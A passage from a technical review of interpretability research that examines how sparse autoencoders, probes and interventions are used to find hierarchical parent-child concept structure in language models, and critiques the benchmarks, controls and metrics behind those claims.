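Several of the zeros follow from the designs. Standard and Matryoshka SAEs contain no links, so they get the parentless features right by default and the others wrong. Tree SAE and HSAE can't give a feature two parents. The single-parent column is more informative, but Tree SAE and HSAE failed there for different reasons. Tree SAE found only ten of the directions, so most of its links could not be right. HSAE found nearly all of them but linked only two children correctly.

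AG-SAE also rejected all 32 decoys, such as a grandparent offered as a parent or one of two true parents offered alone. This is a strong result, but the data suited AG-SAE's criterion. Active features in this data have a strength of about 1, so a true parent whose direction was perpendicular to the child's would have a support of about −1, worse than no parent, but Shen and colleagues gave related features correlated directions. The experiment shows that AG-SAE can recover a mixed structure when children resemble their parents. It does not show how AG-SAE would handle a hierarchy in which each level adds a perpendicular part.

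In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 30,718 features were active. About 65% of them had neither parents nor children, and another 12% had children but no parent. Of the 7,091 features with parents, 5,421 had one, 1,239 had two and 431 had three, so 23.55% of these had more than one. The longest chain contained nine features.

Only 0.33% of these links connect two features of the same dictionary. The rest, like the links that Bricken and colleagues drew, connect features of SAEs that reconstruct the activations separately. In 28% of the links, the parent belongs to the larger dictionary, which would normally hold the narrower features.

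### Why the scores are hard to compare

Shen and colleagues tested a sample of links from each method in three ways, using text not used to build the links. A link passes the prediction test if its parents predict the child's contribution better than fewer parents or the same number of other candidates do. It passes the addition test if the child reduces the reconstruction error by at least 0.1% of its starting value beyond the parents' own reduction. It passes the meaning test if a language model judges the child to be a more specific version of the parent. The first three columns below give the percentage of single-parent links that passed each test. The last column covers all sampled links, including those with several parents where a method allows them.

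| Method | Prediction | Addition | Meaning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.75 | 97.00 | 76.88 | 69.56 |
| HSAE | 92.88 | 92.13 | 56.88 | 51.13 |
| Standard SAEs, linked afterwards | 71.50 | 75.50 | 69.13 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka SAE, linked afterwards | 60.38 | 66.25 | 30.38 | 25.44 |
| Tree SAE | 24.63 | 24.13 | 23.25 | 18.75 |

Children score higher on the prediction test when they repeat their parents' content. Suppose a small dictionary has a dog feature that contributes g. If the labrador feature in a larger dictionary contributes g + l, the dog feature predicts half of that contribution's squared length. If the larger dictionary instead has separate features for g and l, the labrador feature contributes only l, and the dog feature predicts none of it. This second arrangement fails the test even though it fits the refinement claim perfectly.

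Tree SAE is closer to that arrangement, because its parents and children are summed in a single reconstruction. Cao and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.044 between parent and child directions for pairs with perfect coverage in one of their Tree SAEs. A parent at that angle can predict at most 0.2% of its child's contribution, and many unrelated features would predict it just as well. The comparison therefore almost guarantees a low prediction score. This doesn't explain Tree SAE's score of 23% for meaning, which is a more serious failure.

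AG-SAE also trains on differentiable versions of criteria that closely match the prediction and addition tests. In a separate experiment on a fixed dictionary, 66% of its links with several parents passed the prediction test. One round of retraining raised this to 73%, and 97% passed in the final model of the main experiment. Testing on new text rules out simple overfitting to the training text, but the tests still aren't independent of the method. Cao and colleagues' comparison isn't independent either, because Tree SAE came first on a condition that its loss encourages.

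The baselines might also have done better with a different search method. To link features in the standard and Matryoshka SAEs, Shen and colleagues used a similarity score scaled by the features' maximum activations. Cao and colleagues compared four such scores and found that the scaled one gave the worst pairs at every sparsity level. A simpler score, based only on whether features are on or off, gave the best.

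Passing rates also don't account for the links a method leaves out, so a method that keeps only the links most likely to pass will score higher even if it misses most of the hierarchy. HSAE gives a parent to 80% of the features in its three larger dictionaries, or about 22,900, while AG-SAE gives one to 7,091. If the sampled rates hold for all links, about 11,700 of HSAE's links pass all three tests, compared with about 5,100 of AG-SAE's. Selectivity may also explain why standard SAEs whose features were linked after training beat HSAE on meaning, since the search for those links kept only pairs above a threshold.

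The meaning test depends least on any particular design, but the language model acting as judge may supply some of the hierarchy, because it has already learned that "animals" is broader than "dogs", whatever the features do. Luo and colleagues showed their judge examples from two features and asked whether either was a more specific version of the other, without saying which was supposed to be the parent, so a link that put "science" under "physics" could pass. Shen and colleagues' prompt names the parent and the child, so it does test the direction. But the same model that judged the links had also written the features' labels, and neither paper reports how often its judge accepts random pairs. Judging each pair twice, the second time with parent and child reversed, would show how much the answers depend on the proposed order.

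### What a quarter with several parents means for trees

Taken at face value, AG-SAE's graph doesn't fit a single-parent tree. Keeping only one parent for each child would remove 2,101 of its 9,192 links, or 23%. In WordNet, fewer than 2% of noun synsets have more than one parent. Either Gemma's concepts are far less tree-like than WordNet's, or many of these links aren't taxonomic.

Shen and colleagues' main example suggests that some of these links are not hierarchical. A feature for the word "appellant" in legal text has three parents, which respond to appeals courts, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to parties in a lawsuit. All three parents are active on 442 of the child's 484 activations, and the child is active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents fire, so it is almost exactly their overlap. Together the parents predict 55% of the child's contribution,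 while the best of them alone predicts 25%, so the extra parents aren't redundant. But crossed attributes produce this kind of overlap, as when "blue" and "square" combine in a feature for blue squares. The judge's instructions for links with several parents explicitly allow such combinations.

The share of features with several parents also varies with dictionary size. Among features that have parents, 48% have several in the smallest dictionary, compared with 19% in the largest. The parents of a feature in the smallest dictionary must be in that dictionary or a larger one. The higher share may be because a small SAE merges concepts that often occur together, while larger SAEs have separate features for those concepts, which then count as parents. The overall share was similar on biomedical text, at 25%, but reached 33% in a Qwen3.5 model, for which Shen and colleagues used only two dictionaries,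 both large.

The share of features with more than one parent probably depends on the thresholds as well. A minimum coverage of 40% allows a child to fire without its full set of parents most of the time, whereas Grandien and colleagues required 90% for a single link. A stricter minimum would remove both single-parent and multi-parent links, but it is harder for several parents to meet together. If two parents each cover 94% of a child's activations and miss different ones, both fire on only 88% of them, so each would pass a 90% test alone but the pair would fail. A larger margin for adding a parent would also turn some features with two parents into features with one, because at 0.001 another parent can qualify by improving the match to the child by a tenth of a percent of the child's squared length. Shen and colleagues don't report the share at other settings, so 23.55% is not yet an estimate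 of how many concepts in Gemma have more than one parent.

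## Running the method where the answer is known

Nobody knows which concepts in Gemma really have parents, so nobody can count how many of AG-SAE's links are correct. But an analyst can learn how far to trust a method by running it on cases where the answer is known. The analyst can plant a hierarchy and check whether the method finds it. They can also remove everything the network has learned and check whether the method still reports a hierarchy.

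### Two checks, four outcomes

| | Reports no tree when nothing was learned | Still reports a tree when nothing was learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds the planted tree** | Finding a tree in a real network is evidence, and so is finding none | Only a tree better than the untrained network's is evidence |
| **Usually misses the planted tree** | Finding a tree is evidence, but finding none is not | Neither result is informative |

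In practice, a method passes each check only some of the time. Suppose it reports a tree for 90% of planted hierarchies and 5% of untrained networks. A positive result then multiplies the odds of a real tree by 18, so a 50% probability becomes 95%. If the method instead reports a tree for 80% of untrained networks, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and 50% becomes 53%. A result from clustering software that always returns a dendrogram leaves the odds unchanged.

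Sobotka and colleagues ran both checks with their invented entities, and their evidence was that the hierarchy they found matched a tree they had specified in advance. Most hierarchies found with SAEs have no such tree to compare against.

### A forest planted in the activations

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations in 768 dimensions by adding up known directions. It has 16,384 of these true features, and about 34 are active at a time. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, with four children for each parent and three levels below each root. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The directions are random and therefore nearly perpendicular, so both nesting and refinement hold almost exactly.

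They trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 features, and matched every SAE feature to the most similar true one. The F1 score, which is 1 if a feature fires on exactly the right inputs, peaked at about 0.88 for Matryoshka SAEs. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

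Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that the feature directions overlapped more, reconstruction got worse for the other SAEs but better for the matching-pursuit SAEs, even as the latter matched the true features less closely.

Each pick improves the reconstruction, even if the chosen feature is absent from the input. If what remains of the input after several picks points in a random direction, the closest of 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.13 with it. Picking that feature removes about 2% of the remaining squared length. In 256 dimensions, it would remove about 5%. The later picks, which an analyst might interpret as finer levels of a hierarchy, may be the most vulnerable to this effect.

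The benchmark contains a known forest, but it scores single features, not parent-child links. Errors in single features would affect links too. If a child feature is right on 88% of its activations and the parent feature fires on 88% of the inputs where it should, a true pair would have an activation coverage of about 77% and fail a 90% threshold. This assumes that the errors are independent and that false activations add little. Absorption would lower coverage further.

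The ranking of the designs also needs caution. The roots are the most frequent true features, and frequency falls with each level below them. A Matryoshka SAE tends to put frequent features in its smallest part, so it could place the roots there without any sensitivity to hierarchy. That part also had 128 features, the same as the number of roots. Matryoshka SAEs still came first in a deeper forest with two children per parent, but that forest also had 128 roots. If some whole trees were made rare, a feature's level could no longer be inferred from its frequency.

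The ranking also depends on how the SAEs are trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four designs on the same benchmark with their own settings. They measured how close each true feature was to its nearest SAE feature, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. With about 20 active features, the average cosine similarity was 0.31 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.64 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest activations for each input.

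### When features are missing, so are their links

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on simpler data with no hierarchy. They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When the features varied widely in frequency, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three each recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

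This bias would remove the lower levels of a hierarchy first, because a child can't be more frequent than its parent. If an SAE recovered exactly the most frequent 8% of these features, it would find only those active on at least 3% of inputs. It would find a parent active on 4% of inputs but miss all four of its children if they were equally frequent and never occurred together. The analyst would see a flat dictionary even though the data contained a hierarchy.

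*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports an even more complete failure on data with planted parent-child pairs. The data consist of 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs, and the share of nested pairs varies between experiments. None of 200 standard SAEs recovered all the features, and neither did any of 3,300 more that used a faster training method. (In 1,100 of these, full recovery was impossible because the dictionary had only 128 entries.)

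These SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained. In the 200 main runs, the cosine between a typical true feature and its closest SAE feature averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. That is above the roughly 0.35 that 256 random directions would give, but well below the 0.95 required for recovery. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

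Absorption did not appear in the expected form either. No SAE feature pointed closely enough along a combination of two true features to count as a merger, even when every pair was nested. Chanin and colleagues had seen absorption clearly in an SAE with four features, so the difference may come from the much greater overlap here. At the best settings, SAEs matched 4.6% of the features when no pairs were nested and 4.5% when all were. But nesting also made the children 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of nesting. Recovery failed even without nesting, so these SAEs can't fairly test whether links can be found.

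### A hierarchy planted in the task

For units, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, built a hierarchy into the task and trained the network to learn it. In these part-whole hierarchies, the outputs of simple logical functions feed into more complex ones.

In one task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the last two inputs. A network that mirrored this structure would have weak paths between unrelated inputs and outputs. Networks with one hidden layer had this pattern. Networks with two or three hidden layers also solved the task perfectly, but the researchers could not show that the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were weaker in them.

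They therefore changed the training to remove units, and then connections, for as long as the network kept its accuracy. In each layer of the pruned network, they used average linkage to cluster units by which later units each could reach. They then joined clusters in neighbouring layers that were connected mainly to each other.

The method usually found the planted modules when the network was deeper than the task's hierarchy. The tests included a task without separate modules, to check for false positives. On pairs of handwritten digits, where the network had to classify each digit separately, the method found two separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. On a harder task, which used two digits to calculate three outputs, it often found the output modules and, in deeper networks, the digit modules too, but it rarely divided the middle layers correctly.

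The recovered hierarchy also changed with the network's depth. On a task with five levels, shallower networks gave two separate input modules but merged all the later functions into one module. The number of levels in a recovered hierarchy can therefore reflect the number of layers the researcher chose. The thresholds for separating and joining clusters also differed between the logical tasks and the digit tasks, and an analyst studying an unknown task would have no correct answer to guide the choice of thresholds.

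Building a hierarchy into a task is a less certain check on the method than building it into the activations. If the method finds no hierarchy, the network may have solved the task without a matching structure, as the deeper networks seem to have done before pruning. Finding the hierarchy after pruning shows that the pruned network reflects it, but not necessarily that the original network did.

### Dictionaries with random parts

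On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" version could change its decoder directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes only the average number of active features.

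| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature as a classifier | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. This score measures how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a feature, given only a description of that feature. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

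The full comparison is less damaging to SAEs than the closest scores alone. Of the restricted versions, the random decoder came closest on classification and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, so none came closest on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained more variance in all 30.

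The soft-frozen version is also far from random. If s is a feature's starting direction and t is any perpendicular direction, the unit vector 0.8s + 0.6t meets the constraint of a 0.8 cosine with s and has a cosine of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a good deal about a concept. The versions with a fixed random decoder or encoder are stricter baselines, though each still trains its other half.

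All these scores are for single features, so they weaken the case for a hierarchy only indirectly. Tests of meaning often start from feature descriptions. If a partly random dictionary also produces convincing descriptions, a link between two well-described features needs further evidence.

### SAEs on untrained networks

A stricter check is to run the method on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with versions whose weights they had randomized. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, which destroyed the information in the text.

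In many settings, especially in the larger models, interpretability scores were similar for trained and random networks, while the control scored close to chance. But features from the randomised networks mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, whereas features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A high score therefore showed that a feature was easy to describe, but it did not show that the network had learned anything abstract.

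*SAEBench* (2025) compared SAEs trained on the trained Pythia-1B model with SAEs trained on its initial, untrained weights. The SAEs on the trained model did better on most measures that use labelled concepts. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, where they did worse. This test removes the features most closely tied to one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class loses accuracy.

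That exception probably matters little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the perturbation score fell as SAEs trained if the test removed 50 or more features. On SynthSAEBench, the usual version of the score had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features. But the same audit weakens some of the evidence for the trained network. The trained network's SAEs did particularly well on the spurious correlation removal test, which gave a perfect SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Classification with a few features was much more reliable, and it also favoured the trained network.

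The perfect SAE is also a useful control for tree methods. An analyst can run a search for parent-child links on the true features before judging it by its results on a trained SAE. AG-SAE's criterion would probably fail this test on SynthSAEBench, because parents and children there have almost perpendicular directions.

Another reply is to test whether the features are reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 also received high interpretability scores, but their features did not reappear when the SAEs were retrained from different random starts. Retraining the SAEs could therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one where interpretability scores alone could not.

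### Why an untrained network is not a blank

An untrained network still processes real inputs, and its random weights preserve much of their structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z stay active. As Heap and colleagues point out, an SAE may therefore be finding real structure that was already in the input.

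The same is true of trees. Take a wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no constant terms, in which each unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If two inputs meet at an angle θ, the cosine between the layer's outputs is approximately

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

This value rises whenever the inputs become more similar, so the layer keeps their order of similarity. In the toy hierarchy, the cosine is 0.67 between bird and fish and 0.33 between bird and tree. After the random layer, they are 0.73 and 0.50. Pairs that had equal cosines still do, so the tree of the four lowest concepts fits exactly as well as before, even though the layer has not been trained.

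*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared untrained versions of 79 image network designs. The untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far more than chance predicts, although these dimensions differed strongly from those of trained networks. Photographs of birds often have similar backgrounds, so an untrained network could plausibly group some of them together.

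In an untrained language model, the vectors for "bird" and "fish" start out unrelated, but each token's vector is the same wherever it occurs. The attention layers also mix in information from earlier tokens. An SAE could therefore have one feature for the token "York" and another for "York" after "New". The narrower feature would nest perfectly inside the broader one even though the network was never trained.

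### The missing experiment for trees

The CIFAR-100 study described earlier ran the untrained control for a known class tree and found that the tree fitted a classifier with random weights no better than shuffled trees did. But no study seems to have searched for parent-child links in SAEs trained on an untrained language model, or in dictionaries with random directions. Heap and colleagues' versions of the network would be good comparisons.

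| Network | What it retains | What a tree would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with fresh noise for each token | Learned weights, but no information from the text | The method or the architecture can produce it |
| All weights random | Which tokens occur, and which occur together | The statistics of the text are enough |
| Random layers with learned token vectors | Text statistics and learned similarities between words | The token vectors are enough |
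| Fully trained | Everything | The trained layers add something, if this tree is clearly better than the other three |

The analyst would train the same kind of SAE on each network and run the same search for links. Besides counting links, the analyst should check whether each child is narrower than its parent, a property that Grandien and colleagues measured for images, and whether the same links reappear when the SAE is retrained. Repeating the search with random decoder directions on the trained network would show how much of the result depends on what the SAE learned.

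The SAEs should also have similar activation rates. If a rare feature activates only three times, an unrelated feature that is active on 20% of tokens has a 0.8% chance of being active all three times. With 100 such broad features, each of these rare features would have 0.8 false parents on average. An SAE with more broad features would therefore produce more links, whether or not its network was trained.

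A comparison also needs more than one untrained network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) studies a different structure, the directed simplicial complex, which extends a graph from pairs of nodes to larger groups. In one small network design, five of twelve complexes from untrained networks were larger than the corresponding trained ones, and sizes varied strongly between random starts.

If the trained network's tree is no better than an untrained network's, the analyst cannot cite it as evidence of what training added. The trained network could still contain a hierarchy, because the inputs may have a real one that both networks preserve.

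## Intervening to see whether the model uses the hierarchy

A hierarchy in a network's activations may have no effect on the network's answers. A model could have a direction that separates birds from fish but not use it when someone asks whether penguins lay eggs. To test for an effect, the analyst intervenes by changing the activations and checks whether the output changes as the hierarchy predicts. But the analyst must first find a direction to change, usually by training a classifier, and the classifier can add structure that wasn't in the activations.

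### What a trained probe can supply

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

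A linear probe on representations from ELMo, an early language model, predicted the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's success with real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probe does almost as well with random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units cut its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% but lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

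They also ran this check on grammatical trees. For each word in a sentence, the probe had to find the word directly above it in the tree. In the control version, each word had a fixed, randomly chosen rule that attached it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls don't resemble natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag in the control. This objection is weaker for taxonomies. A corgi is a dog in every sentence, so a probe could learn the real taxonomy by memorising words, just as it learns the random tags.

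Testing the probe on new words rules out simple memorisation, but a probe trained on "robin" and "sparrow" may still classify "thrush" correctly because it resembles them, without using the relation between a bird and its parent category. A stricter test leaves whole branches of the hierarchy out of training. If a rule for getting from a child to its parent also works for parents in those branches, it captures something about the relation itself.

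Even a sound probe may find a direction that the model does not use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions in three model families, ranging from the simple difference between two groups' mean activations to one adjusted for the activations' covariance. When side effects were held equal, the direction that best predicted a concept differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour.

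### Mapping children to their parents

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, combined tests on held-out branches with interventions. They studied places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

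The method uses a separate linear map for each step up the hierarchy, such as one from city to country and another from country to region.

1. Record the model's state s for the child at an earlier layer and its state o for the parent at a later one.
2. Approximate the model's own computation between the two states by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, averaged over eight examples.
3. Run the map backwards from the parent's state to get a vector v for "part of Japan" or "is a mammal".
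4. To read a child's parent, choose the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's state.
5. To change the parent from c to c′, add a multiple of v(c′) − v(c) to the child's state at every layer. The intervention succeeds if c′ becomes more probable than c.

Because W comes from the model's own computation and only eight examples, it can memorise much less than an ordinary probe. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. One baseline is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, and the other uses the average state of a parent's children as the parent's vector.

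| Domain | Accuracy, maps | Accuracy, SVM | Interventions, maps | Interventions, SVM | Interventions, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The maps beat both baselines in every domain, even though the SVM was trained on some of the test data. Sakata and colleagues included that data because the SVM cannot predict a parent it has never seen. The accuracies themselves are harder to interpret, because they average over levels with different numbers of possible parents. If the only candidates for the last step in the test on places are Asia and Africa, a random guess is right half the time.

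The result was different for the largest model, Qwen3 14B. On organisms, the maps changed its answer only 12% of the time and the simple averages 15%. When Sakata and colleagues replaced their multiple-choice prompt with plain sentences such as "X is a Y", these figures rose to 47% and 54%. For places, the vectors that best revealed the hierarchy were again not the ones that most affected the output. With the plain prompt, the maps were far more accurate than the averages at reading the parents of places (0.84 against 0.43), but the averages were better at changing them (0.79 against 0.71).

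The difference between reading a hierarchy from the model and showing that the model uses it is even clearer when maps are applied to new domains. A map trained on one domain often identified parents in another fairly well, but interventions with it worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. An analyst who measured only accuracy might have reported that the model had a general-purpose representation of hierarchy.

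### How much structure the maps reveal

The models have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions, but the maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to about 150 to 250. They conclude that hierarchical information occupies a relatively small subspace. However, the data for Llama 3.1 8B include 168 countries, and 160 dimensions are almost enough to give each one its own perpendicular direction. A subspace of this size could therefore hold a flat list of parents as easily as a tree.

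They also report that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes. They placed a growing ball around each concept vector, recorded when clusters joined and loops formed, and compared these records between sets of vectors. The average distance between records was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and nouns from sources such as film reviews. But the concept vectors had passed through the inverted maps and had length one, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model. This difference could explain part of the result. Vectors for flat categories, produced by the same kind of map, would be a fairer comparison.

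All these results cover only facts the model already knew. Sakata and colleagues kept a parent-child pair only if the model chose the right parent in a multiple-choice test. This is reasonable, since there is no point in searching for knowledge the model lacks. The filter removed few places but more than half of the research topics, leaving 1,959 of 4,464 at the lowest level for Llama 3.1 8B. That model's accuracy of 0.52 on research topics therefore applies only to the part of the hierarchy it had already got right.

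The filter also helps explain one error. The maps correctly placed the dolphin in Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then placed Cetacea among the fish. The model had passed the test on Cetacea and mammals, so the mistake came from the map. In another case, the maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but gave Eastern Asia at the next level up. Each level has its own map, and nothing makes the answers at different levels agree. This has the advantage of not forcing the results into a tree, but it also means that a high average accuracy does not show that the model follows one consistent path from dolphin to mammal.

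The interventions have a similar limit. Changing the parent of Paris from France to Germany tests whether the vectors control the answer to "Paris is part of", but not whether the model uses that answer for anything else, such as inferring the language people speak there. A further control would subtract the vector for France and add a random vector of the same length. If Germany then often became more probable than France, part of the original intervention's success would come from removing France rather than adding Germany.

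### A prediction about feature families

Zhang and colleagues started from a theory instead of a probe. Their theory gives a boundary, α²k/(k − 1), above which an SAE's penalty favours one shared direction for k active children. A family with a higher boundary should therefore show less sharing.

On artificial data, the predicted boundary was within 5.3% of the observed one in all 30 settings. That test compared the loss of the two codes directly, so it confirms the algebra but not how trained SAEs behave. Trained SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings, and all four misses were in families of 16 children.

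For the test on a real model, Pythia-160m, the researchers preregistered their measure and their criterion for success. They took 50 WordNet families, each with 4 to 10 children whose names are single tokens. They measured sharing in each family as the fraction of children that had the same strongest SAE feature. They estimated α² from the children's activations and, since they had no count of active children, used the family size K in place of k. The theory predicted a negative correlation between the estimated boundary and the measured sharing, and the criterion was −0.6 or lower, but the correlation was +0.41.

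Family size explains most of this failure. In a family of K children, some feature must be the strongest for at least one child, so the measured sharing cannot fall below 1/K, which is 1/4 for four children and 1/10 for ten. The factor K/(K − 1) in the estimated boundary also falls as families grow, from 1.33 for four children to 1.11 for ten. Both quantities are therefore higher in small families, which produces a positive correlation whatever the SAE has learned. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted 1/K from the sharing measure, the correlations were close to zero. The preregistration was valuable because it prevented the misleading measure from being replaced without disclosure by one that gave better-looking results.

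They then designed a second measure on those 50 families. It scores the SAE's decoder directions against a direction for the whole family and against one for each child, then subtracts the average child score from the family score. At layer 6, the family's direction is the mean of its members, and at layer 11 it is the axis along which they vary most. Controlling for family size, the correlations with the predicted ordering were −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. They then fixed every step of the procedure and applied it to WordNet families they had not used before, where the correlations were −0.605 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 for 41 families at layer 11.

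As a control, they replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of 500 random groupings gave correlations as strong as the real ones, which gives p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws. The signal had not yet formed at layer 3, and at layer 11 the simple mean did not do significantly better than the random groupings (p = 0.108).

### Whether the measures build in the correlation

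The correlation also appears in new families, so it is not the result of a lucky choice of families. It could still follow from the geometry of the measures, which would produce it in new families too.

Suppose an SAE has a separate feature for every child in every family and no shared features at all. Each child is v + αr, where v is the parent's direction and r is a private perpendicular direction, both of length one. If a score is the cosine with the closest decoder direction, every child scores 1. The family mean scores

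√[(1 + α²/K) / (1 + α²)].

For a family of five, this is 0.92 when α² = 0.25 and 0.77 when α² = 1. As α² increases between these values, the gap between the family score and the child score falls from −0.08 to −0.23, and the predicted boundary rises. The gap and the boundary would have a strong negative correlation even though no family had crossed the boundary and the SAE coded them all the same way. Controlling for family size would not remove the correlation, since K is 5 throughout.

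This may account for the real correlations, depending on details of the scores, and the risk is serious because the estimate of α² and the family directions come from the same activations. The random siblings only partly rule it out. Real families range from tight ones, such as months, to loose ones, whereas groups of unrelated words are all likely to be about equally scattered. α² would then vary little across the random groups, so their correlation would be weak even if the measures alone caused the strong correlation in real families. Better controls would use groups that are as tight as the real families but cut across WordNet's categories, or would recompute the scores with an artificial dictionary that has one feature per child.

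Zhang and colleagues also added directions to the model's activations at layer 6. The table shows the median change in the advantage of the parent's name over other words, measured in logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities).

| Change | Median shift |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
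| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The effect is specific, because random directions do almost nothing and the reversed direction lowers the parent's score. It is also small, since a shift of 0.0523 raises the odds of the parent's name by about 5%. Removing the direction has an even smaller effect, so the model may not depend much on that direction in ordinary use.

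Because the parent and child directions produced equal shifts, the experiment neither shows nor rules out a separate variable for the parent. A child vector v + αr contains the parent's direction, v, so with α = 0.5, a child vector of length one would have 89% of the parent's effect even if r had none. Adding v and r separately would be more informative. If the model represents the parent as a separate component, adding v should make the parent's name more probable, and adding r should not. Zhang and colleagues name this comparison as a next step.

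### Predictions that distinguish a hierarchy

The relation between a category and its members runs in one direction, so whatever is true of all animals is true of birds, but something true of birds need not be true of all animals. Similarity is symmetric, and in the toy hierarchy the cosine between bird and animal is 0.82 in either order. A network that extends facts only by similarity would therefore extend a fact from birds to animals as readily as from animals to birds.

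| Intervention | If the network uses a separate parent | If it uses only similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Change what holds for all animals | All birds and fish inherit the change, typical or not | Typical animals inherit it more than unusual ones |
| Change what holds for birds | Animals in general stay as they were | The change spreads to animals and to similar categories |
| Turn a bird into a fish | It remains an animal, with the inferences that follow | The inferences depend on how close it ends up to other animals |
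| Change a direction shared by a random group | No consistent change in the members or in what follows about them | The same, if the group's members are not alike |

In the toy vectors, bird is o + a + b. Replacing a with p turns the bird into a kind of plant and should change every inference that depends on its being an animal. Replacing b with f turns the bird into a fish and leaves the animal part, o + a, unchanged. An intervention on the parent should also work for children that the analyst did not use to find the parent's direction. Otherwise, the direction may only be an average of the children in the sample.

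The random groups should match the real family in size and in how similar their members' vectors are. Otherwise, the real family could respond more consistently just because its members have similar vectors.

### Experiments that test part of the asymmetry

The experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues comes closest to testing this in language models, because it changes an internal state and measures an inference. Finding the part of the activations that encodes "is a kind of" requires training, which could learn an arbitrary link between activations and answers. To check for this, they added a control task in which the model had to answer "chart" or "view" instead of "yes" or "no". The interventions always scored lower on the control, so the method was not simply learning such a link.

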